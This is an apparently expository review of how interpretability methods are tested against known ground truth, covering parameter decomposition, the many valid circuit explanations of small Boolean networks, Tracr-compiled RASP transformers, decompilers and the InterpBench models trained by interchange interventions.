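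Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with trial components. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network gives the same output as the original. Braun and colleagues tested the method by comparing its components with the mechanisms they believed each toy network contained. They reported that the two matched, with a small error, in three kinds of network: one with superposition, one that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread its functions over several layers.

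Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe serious practical problems with APD. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only if the user sets the number of active components almost exactly right. APD also relies on gradient attributions, which they note are often poor estimates of causal importance.

Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into many simple matrices, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact and a piece with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training keeps the output the same under this random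 shrinking and pushes the importance scores towards zero, so a piece can keep a high score only if removing it would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that APD could not handle in practice. But a mechanism may consist of several pieces, possibly in different layers, and someone has to group them. The researchers could do this easily in the toy networks because they knew what mechanisms to expect, so the tests don't show that the grouping would work on a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

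### The network that probably did something else

The second toy network, called compressed computation, has 100 inputs but only 50 ReLU neurons. It is trained to return x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A connection around the neurons carries x forward, so the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLU functions. Inputs are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1.

The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, or about 0.083 averaged over all 100 functions. The trained network did better, with an error of about 0.06, and treated all its inputs much alike. The network therefore seemed to have found a way to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, a form of superposition that applies to computation as well as storage. The expected decomposition had one component for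 each function.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the advantage to an unintended feature of the design. The network represents its inputs as random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so the connection that bypasses the neurons adds small amounts of the other inputs to each output. The target contains no such mixture, so training pushes the neurons to cancel it as well as compute the ReLU functions. The paper separates these two tasks and finds that the advantage grows with the amount of mixing and disappears without it. The neurons' directions also lie mostly among the 50 directions that matter most for the mixing.

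Braun and colleagues knew what they had trained the network to do, and inferred from its low error how it did it. This is the same mistake as grading attributions against the rule that generated the training data. It is harder to notice here because, when a method returns the expected components, the method and the expected answer seem to confirm each other. One component per function could still be a useful way to split the weights, since the network does respond to each input separately. But the match between components and functions is no longer evidence that parameter decomposition can find computation in superposition. The results on the first toy network don't depend on this inference. The network that spreads functions over several layers extends the compressed-computation design, so it may have the same flaw.

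A changed version of the network does seem to work as its makers intended, so it could provide the test that the original was meant to be. It leaves out the connection that bypasses the neurons, and its training penalises the fourth power of each error instead of the square, so ignoring any function completely greatly increases the loss. Each input then activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the network computes all 100 functions about equally well. Copying one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons usually makes the network output the second input's function, which is direct evidence about the mechanism, not just the error.

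Researchers have moved on to larger networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies another version, which uses adversarial ablations, to language models. The 2026 paper calls components that meet all its conditions "strong candidates" for a network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

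*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a problem with the conditions themselves. All current versions of parameter decomposition reward using as few components as possible, so if two mechanisms do the same job, the method can keep one and drop the other. Faithful circuits can have the same gap. The paper tests this on a toy network designed to contain redundant mechanisms. The decomposition missed many parts of the attention layer, and the leftover weights, which the method treats as inactive, contained equivalents of the parts it had found.

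## Boolean networks small enough to list every explanation

In a very small network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and test them all, so they don't overlook a redundant mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true (1) or false (0). Their main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found that the field's usual criteria almost never pick out a single explanation.

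### An XOR network worked by hand

A network with four hidden units shows how this can happen:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2) + h3 + h4, where a value above 0.5 counts as true

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
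| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h1 is positive when at least one input is true (OR). The unit h2 is positive only when both are true (AND), so a value of zero means "not both" (NAND). XOR is true when OR and NAND are both true. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds XOR from these two units. Of the other two units, h3 is positive when only x1 is true and h4 is positive when only x2 is true, so XOR is true when either unit is positive. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this second version.

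The network still gives all four right answers with h3 and h4 set to zero, or with h1 and h2 set to zero instead. Of the 16 possible subsets of hidden units, six reproduce its behaviour: each pair alone, three sets of three units, and all four units together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the two pairs.

Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. With h1 and h2 alone, one could say that the output is true when h1 is on and h2 is off, or that it is true when exactly one of them is on. The two rules disagree only when h2 is on and h1 is off, and no input produces that combination.

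### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues tested two search orders that researchers use on larger models. One starts with the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small:

1. List the sub-networks that connect the inputs to the output, and run each one with the rest of the network removed. Keep those that make no errors.
2. Go through each remaining circuit layer by layer and look for logic gates that fit its neurons. A gate fits if some threshold divides the neuron's activations into "true" and "false" as the gate predicts from the values already assigned to the previous layer.

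The other order starts with the algorithm:

1. List formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT. For the networks in the main example, there are 56 of suitable depth.
2. Try to match the intermediate steps of each formula to groups of neurons, and test each match with interchange interventions. Keep a match if the network and the formula agree after every swap.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting with the circuit, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. When they started with the algorithm instead, they tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

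### How different the explanations are

The appendix describes another XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Half of them label one first-layer neuron NAND, and half label it NOR. The neuron's activation has three levels, depending on how many inputs are true, so the threshold between true and false can go in either of the two gaps between levels. If the neuron could represent a count, nobody would have to choose between the labels, so some of the ambiguity comes from interpreting every neuron as true or false.

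The 24 interpretations also overlap heavily. Across the four possible inputs, they give the neurons only six different sets of values. Four interpretations share each set and differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of inputs that never occurs, like the two rules for h1 and h2.

Four of the 56 formulas matched this network, in 12 ways altogether, but the formulas also overlap. "NAND and OR" is the same calculation as "neither AND nor NOR" with the labels true and false exchanged, and the other two formulas form a similar pair. Treating each pair as one formula leaves six matches, which still differ in location because OR can be matched to either of two neurons.

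The raw counts therefore exaggerate the problem, but the criteria still fail to identify one explanation. The network itself is fully known, since its weights determine the output for every input and every intervention; only the shorter description is not unique. An answer key for a known model should therefore specify what the description has to predict. If the key for the hand-built network listed only h1 and h2, a method that returned h3 and h4, which do the same job, would count as wrong. Training that forces a network to use one chosen circuit can avoid this.

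### Size, number of tasks and training

The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The interpretation counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

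Training a network with three neurons per hidden layer on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Beyond four, the number showed no clear change. Spare capacity is therefore probably part of the reason a network has many explanations.

Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The average number of algorithm matches stayed at about 9.9. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that matched. Several explanations also fitted untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

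Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. They searched only the narrow final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each remains valid when combined with all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so the result provides little evidence about wide layers.

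### Stricter criteria

More demanding tests eliminate some explanations. If the hand-built network runs on the input (0, 0) but h2 takes its value from (1, 1), the rule "exactly one of h1 and h2 is on" predicts true. The output is false, so only the rule "h1 on and h2 off" remains.

Interventions can also reveal the second pair of units. If the network runs on (1, 0) but h1 is given its value from (0, 0), an explanation that includes only OR and NAND predicts false, but h3 keeps the output true. If h3 is given its value from (0, 0) instead, the explanation that includes only h3 and h4 wrongly predicts false. An explanation that includes both pairs, and says that either can make the output true, predicts the output correctly after every swap.

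*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a model in which two units copy the same input and the output is true if either unit is. Exchanging them leaves the model unchanged, so no preference for simplicity can favour one over the other. Adding interventions on each unit leaves only the explanation that contains both. Extra tests never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The algorithm-first search had also already required agreement after every swap.

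Simplicity is also hard to define. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four definitions of a minimal circuit and gives a six-component XOR network for which they give different results. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They prefer to require a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. In the hand-built network, this requirement would rule out an explanation containing only one pair, because the omitted pair can also produce the right output by itself.

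### When predicting interventions is enough

Someone who needs an explanation for a practical purpose may not care whether it is unique. Either pair in the hand-built network is enough to predict the network's answers, but stopping it from computing XOR requires disabling both pairs. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation can be good enough if it lets its users make the predictions and changes they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, since the choice of questions affects which explanations are acceptable.

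The type of intervention also matters in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model needed these neurons to have roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they stored anything about a particular city.

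Yavuz then studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first step's question often made a model prefer the intermediate answer, France. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some results. Yavuz searched only the selected neurons, so others might have provided further alternatives.

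### Treating equivalent explanations as one

If several explanations are equivalent, one could count them as a single answer. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence for two models, they create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the models can't be distinguished this way, and 0 means they always can.

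The score was tested on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its elements, and each was represented by 100 transformers. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are. One weakness is that creating the variants requires starting from a circuit, which may be incomplete or one of many when the model is unfamiliar.

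The level of detail also matters, because if an interpretation states only which function a model computes, all models that compute it are equivalent. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that matching function is probably the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits implement the same function. By that standard, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition would count as the same, which would hide the difference their investigators wanted to explain.

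In some language models, different circuits seem interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involves copying an earlier token, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance.

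Two circuits can each do a task in isolation without serving as backups for each other in the full model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that share only 4.1% of their combined connections, yet both always score the right name above the wrong one in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about as good as guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. In the hand-built XOR network, by contrast, either member of a pair can take over when the other is removed. An optimiser that searches thousands of connections may also find a circuit that works in isolation but has little to do with how the full model normally works.

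*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives stronger evidence against assuming that circuits are equivalent. Using the same task and GPT-2 small, Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst must make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of performance, using only settings from published software. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The circuits agreed in behaviour barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 48% of the analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Makou and colleagues had used one extraction method throughout, which may explain why their circuits were much more alike. Researchers therefore need to test in each case whether circuits are interchangeable.

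Even the way circuits are compared can create a false impression of agreement. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap was 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had ranked those by their order in the network. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Different versions of the extraction did agree on which training conditions produced larger circuits. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers who claim two models share a circuit also report the extraction rule, the treatment of ties and a random baseline.

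## Transformers compiled from a written program

Listing every possible explanation of a network is practical only for networks with a handful of neurons. A compiler avoids the search by starting with the explanation. Someone writes a short program, and the compiler converts it into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The weights are not trained, so researchers know which program the network runs.

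### RASP, a language for transformers

The usual language for these programs is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per input token. The language provides two sequences to begin with: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. A program builds new sequences in two ways:

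- **Elementwise operations** apply the same function at every position, so `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. They correspond to a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.
- **Select and aggregate** move information between positions. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head.

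RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer can't repeat a layer as often as it likes.

The example here is `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Weiss and colleagues used it in a program that checks brackets. If closing brackets ever make up a larger fraction of the text so far than opening ones, some bracket has closed before it opened. In the version for "x", the program has three lines:

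1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

### Compiling the program

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe in *Tracr*, turns such a program into weights in six steps:

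1. It draws the program as a graph, in which `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`, and `is_x` depends on `tokens`.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. For `is_x`, these are 0 and 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. The first line of the program becomes a feed-forward block, and the other two become one attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, starting with attention, so `is_x` goes in the second layer and the head in the third. The first and fourth layers do nothing.
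5. It gives every variable its own dimensions, which no other variable may use, and stacks the blocks.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 of them per position, and the compiler labels each one. Twelve describe the input and two hold the program's variables. For the input x, a, c, x, they end up as follows:

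| Dimension | Source | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tokens:a | input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tokens:b | input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tokens:c | input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| indices:0 | input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| indices:1 | input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| indices:2 | input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| indices:3 | input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one | input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is_x | feed-forward layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
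| frac_prevs | attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The other three dimensions are zero at these positions. One of them, tokens:bos, is 1 only at a marker that Tracr requires at the start of every input.

The feed-forward layer in effect copies tokens:x into is_x, which the attention head then averages. At the third token, c, the head gives a raw score of 100 to each of the first three tokens, 0 to the fourth and 50 to the start marker. After the softmax, a score of 100 gets about 5 × 10²¹ times as much attention as a score of 50, so the first three tokens each get an attention weight of almost exactly one third. The average of is_x over those three tokens is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

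The start marker is there because attention weights always add up to 1, even when a RASP program selects no positions. In that case, the marker has the highest score and receives the attention.

### An early test: ACDC in 2023

Researchers soon used compiled models to test a method for finding circuits. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated a search that had been done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with every connection in the network and works backward from the output. It ablates each connection in turn and removes it permanently if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections are the proposed circuit.

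"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on two Tracr programs, `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list. It runs ACDC at many thresholds and uses the AUROC, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well ACDC separates the circuit's connections from the rest.

| Program | Connections in the circuit | Zero ablation | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
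| `frac_prevs` | 10 | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| Reverse a list | 15 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

(A score below 0.5 need not mean worse than guessing here, because they filled the gaps between thresholds with the most pessimistic values.)

The scores are perfect because setting a connection outside the circuit to zero doesn't change a compiled model's output. Either the connection already carries only zeros or the next component doesn't use what it carries. The choice of threshold therefore hardly matters. ACDC was also compared with a rival method that learns by gradient descent which components to keep. When the task was to pick out components instead of connections, both methods scored 1.000 on both programs, so that version of the test couldn't rank them.

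Trained networks lack this clean separation. On the GPT-2 small task about Mary and John, using the measure of change that Conmy and colleagues prefer, ACDC's score fell from 0.869 with interchange interventions to 0.539 with zero ablation. Zero ablation was therefore the worse choice for GPT-2, even though it had given better results on compiled models.

Interchange interventions can miss a connection that `frac_prevs` needs. The head's attention pattern depends only on the positions, which are the same in every input. Swapping in the positions from a second input therefore changes nothing, so ACDC deletes the connection. Conmy and colleagues randomised the positions in the second input to prevent this, but the scores were still low. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses the same program to argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation. If an ablation never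 removes information about position, the circuit doesn't need to include the connections that carry it. So even when every weight is known, the correct circuit can be defined only for a particular ablation.

The two programs also had no backup mechanisms, which ACDC handles badly. Conmy and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer built by hand, whose output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). When x and y are both 1, the output is 1. Setting x to zero leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes x. Setting y to zero as well would lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y and reports only half of the mechanism.

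### Why compiled models may be too easy

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) lists the ways Tracr's transformers differ from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in Tracr's transformers are zero, they have no superposition, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. For `frac_prevs`, the weights of the first feed-forward layer are distributed very differently from those of a transformer trained on the same task. Sun and Toneva add that the attention in Tracr's transformers is always all-or-nothing and that Tracr's rules for assigning layers often produce more layers than a program needs.

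Each variable also has its own dimension, so someone could read off the algorithm by watching one number at a time. A method that works only when features line up with single dimensions would do well on these models and fail on a network that stores features in other directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the activation space to hide this alignment. They advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

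It is debatable whether a method's failure on compiled models is more informative than its success. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on those compiled by Tracr, so compiled models are suitable for testing methods, though not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because a method might rely on something that only trained models have.

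*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that compares inputs that use a circuit with inputs that don't. A compiled model does only one task, so every input uses the circuit, and the paper had to simulate its usual procedure for the four Tracr programs it tested. A poor score on those programs would have been weak evidence about how well the method works on a language model.

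### Compressing the activations

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by forcing their activations into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix that compresses what a layer writes and expands it again when another layer reads it, and kept all other weights fixed. The training loss penalised wrong outputs and any departure from the original model's activations at each layer.

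The `frac_prevs` model needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to perform about as well as before. With 8 dimensions, the three most important quantities (tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly kept separate directions, while the compression discarded the tokens a, b and c. The positions shared overlapping directions, a form of superposition that does little harm because only one position's dimension is active at a time. The directions for tokens:x and is_x also overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

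A second program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. It finds each number's place by counting how many others are smaller, then moves the number there. The compiled model has one dimension for each possible place and stores a number's place as a 1 in the matching dimension. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seemed to represent each place by the size of a single value instead.

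Even limited training can lose the ground truth. Here, training changed only one matrix, under a loss designed to preserve the computation, yet the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly. The change did not show in the model's accuracy.

Compression also left much of the unrealistic structure in place. Gupta and colleagues point out that components consisting entirely of zeros remain. They instead train new transformers to follow the compiled programs, which gives more natural weights.

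### A larger collection of programs

RASP is awkward to write, so at first there were few compiled models to test on. *TracrBench* increased the number of available programs to 121. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43. The largest compiled transformers have 2.7 million parameters.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped language models would write the programs. To count as a success, a program had to compile, give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, and produce a transformer that did the same. Given 20 examples and five tries per task, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 57 of 101 programs (56%), mostly the short ones. When it wrote them in Python, it succeeded on 96%. The researchers wrote the missing programs themselves.

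### Recovering the program from the weights

A compiler can also generate training data for a decompiler, which takes weights and returns a program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to reverse the process. The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its answers gave the same outputs as the original programs.

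The second figure is a generous measure of success, because a program can give the right outputs using the wrong steps. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program, although only about 5% were exact duplicates. Sometimes the difference is harmless. For example, the decompiler took the absolute value of a count where the original had replaced negative values with zero, which gives the same result because a count is never negative.

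Thurnherr and Riesen doubted that their decompiler would work on trained transformers, whose weights are much denser. The decompiler was also about 1,000 times larger than the models it decompiled.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use a different method that does work on some ordinary trained transformers. They rewrite the whole network as a very long program in a variant of RASP, with separate variables for the different paths through the layers. They then use ablation to remove lines, and count the shortened program as a success if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

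In one example, two networks were trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The one-layer network was converted into a 56-line program, and the four-layer network into one with 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. These compute every character's share at once, as `frac_prevs` does for a single character, and choose the character with the largest share.

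The networks were trained on short inputs and tested on inputs up to three times as long. Where a network still performed well on the longer inputs, decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule). It failed for every network that did not perform well on the longer inputs.

These results partly answer the complaint that compiled models are unrealistic, because they show that trained transformers can learn the same kinds of program that Tracr compiles, even if they store them in very different weights. Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that those networks contain no short program, but the evidence for this is weaker. Decompilation worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not 3 deep. The network for depth 3 violated one of the method's assumptions, which probably explains the failure.

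### Newer compilers, and language models that write weights

Several projects have extended what a compiler can do. *ALTA* (2024) compiles programs into transformers that use the same weights in every layer, though it has limited support for arithmetic. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA to store a true-or-false variable in one dimension, which reduces the number of weights. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 system called AlgorithmicLM that combines the compiled weights of several algorithms. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles one language model into another, but this doesn't provide a readable account of the workings to test against, because the original model was itself trained.

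Language models can now write neural networks without a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) has AI agents write transformers directly, with no intermediate language. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a small feed-forward network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. Its three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. An earlier network, which scored 517, used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two of its hidden units track the ball's direction, four predict where the ball will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

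To check this account, Goworek and colleagues gave the network's weights to two language models, which could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both wrote Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Networks like this could serve as known models for a wider range of tasks than RASP programs cover, but they share the weaknesses of Tracr's models. The two best Breakout networks used only 4% and 6% of their weights, with values as high as 1,000, while a network trained on the same game used nearly all of its weights, none as large as 9. Small networks are also much easier to read and write than large ones. On the 42 tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall, and the AI agents tested could not yet repair faults in language models by editing their weights.

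The approach also works best for tasks that someone can write as a program. When Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a network to recognise handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same shape reached 97%. Recognising digits is the kind of task people use neural networks for, and neither RASP nor GPT-6 Astra has yet produced a network that does it well and whose workings are known in advance.

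## Transformers trained to follow a given program

A program can leave out part of what a network does. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on images of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. Their program contains this rule but not how to recognise digits, which the network had to learn from the images.

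Interchange intervention training fixes which component does which job and sets the weights by gradient descent. Researchers have used it to make transformers that follow a known program but look more like ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do.

### How the training works

Each training step has three parts:

1. Choose a variable in the program and the component of the network that should store it.
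2. Run the program and the network on one input, but give the variable and the component the values they have on a second input.
3. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.

The adjustment changes the weights that compute the swapped activation as well as those that use it.

A network can score perfectly on such swaps even when a unit contains part of a variable it shouldn't store. The small network that computes whether both its inputs are true had a perfect score after one training step. But its unit h1, which should store only x1, went from 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 to 0.50·x1 + 0.05·x2, so it contained as much of x2 as before. The step had changed the other weights and the bias just enough to put the output on the right side of zero after every swap.

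### Components that the training never tests

In *InterpBench*, Gupta and colleagues point out a larger gap. The training swaps only the components that have a role in the program, so the others can do anything that doesn't spoil those swaps. Their example is a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three units, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The following network fits that description:

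- a = 3x + 2 (the circuit)
- b = x
- c = −x
- output = a + b + c

At x = 1, the model correctly outputs 5. Replacing a with its value at x = 4 changes the output to 14, which matches the program. But replacing b with its value at x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, although b should have no effect. Interchange intervention training never makes this last replacement, so it never penalises the error.

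Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss. The strict version of the training combines three penalties:

- **Behaviour:** without any swap, the output should be correct.
- **Interchange:** after a swap inside the circuit, the output should match the program's output after the same swap.
- **Strictness:** after a swap outside the circuit, the output should still be correct for the original input.

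This still allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. Suppose a = 3x − 5, b = 7 and c = 0. Swapping b between inputs changes nothing, because b is always 7, but setting b to zero lowers every output by 7. The strictness loss also covers only inputs like those used in training. If x ranged from 0 to 10, b could be 7 + ReLU(x − 10), which is constant over that range and grows beyond it.

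At first, each strictness step swapped only one outside component. For later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random subset at once, averaging half of the outside components. They did this to discourage backup behaviour, in which unswapped components become active and help the network reach the right answer.

### The 86 models

InterpBench is also the name of the resulting collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers. Gupta and colleagues count 85 based on RASP programs and one based on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, while later users of the collection count 84 and two. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the 85 programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Typical tasks are to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", flag words that suggest spam, or remove consecutive duplicates.

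For each program, they compiled a transformer with Tracr and then trained a new one to match it, layer by layer. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, but Tracr usually needs only one or two, so some heads have no role. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer. They trained each of the 16 program-based models in their experiments until it passed every sampled swap on validation data, both inside and outside the circuit. This usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

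The collection is less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that one of the released models was defective and that 48 others each had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept. Many of the programs only apply a function, such as squaring or the cosine, to each number, which probably explains much of the duplication. When Tan and colleagues applied the same training method to 30 more TracrBench programs, 21 of the transformers didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

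### Does the network use only its circuit?

Gupta and colleagues swapped each component's activations in turn and counted how often the output changed. In the strictly trained models, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most of these components it never did. Most components inside the circuit had a much larger effect. Without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuit also had large effects. Replacing activations with averages also clearly separated components inside the circuit from those outside it.

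One circuit contains a component that seems to do nothing. The program returns its input unchanged, and swapping this component did not change the output. A method that omits the component would score lower, even though omitting it appears to be correct.

The separation is still much clearer than in GPT-2 small. There, swapping an attention head in the Mary-and-John circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a head outside it, and some heads outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

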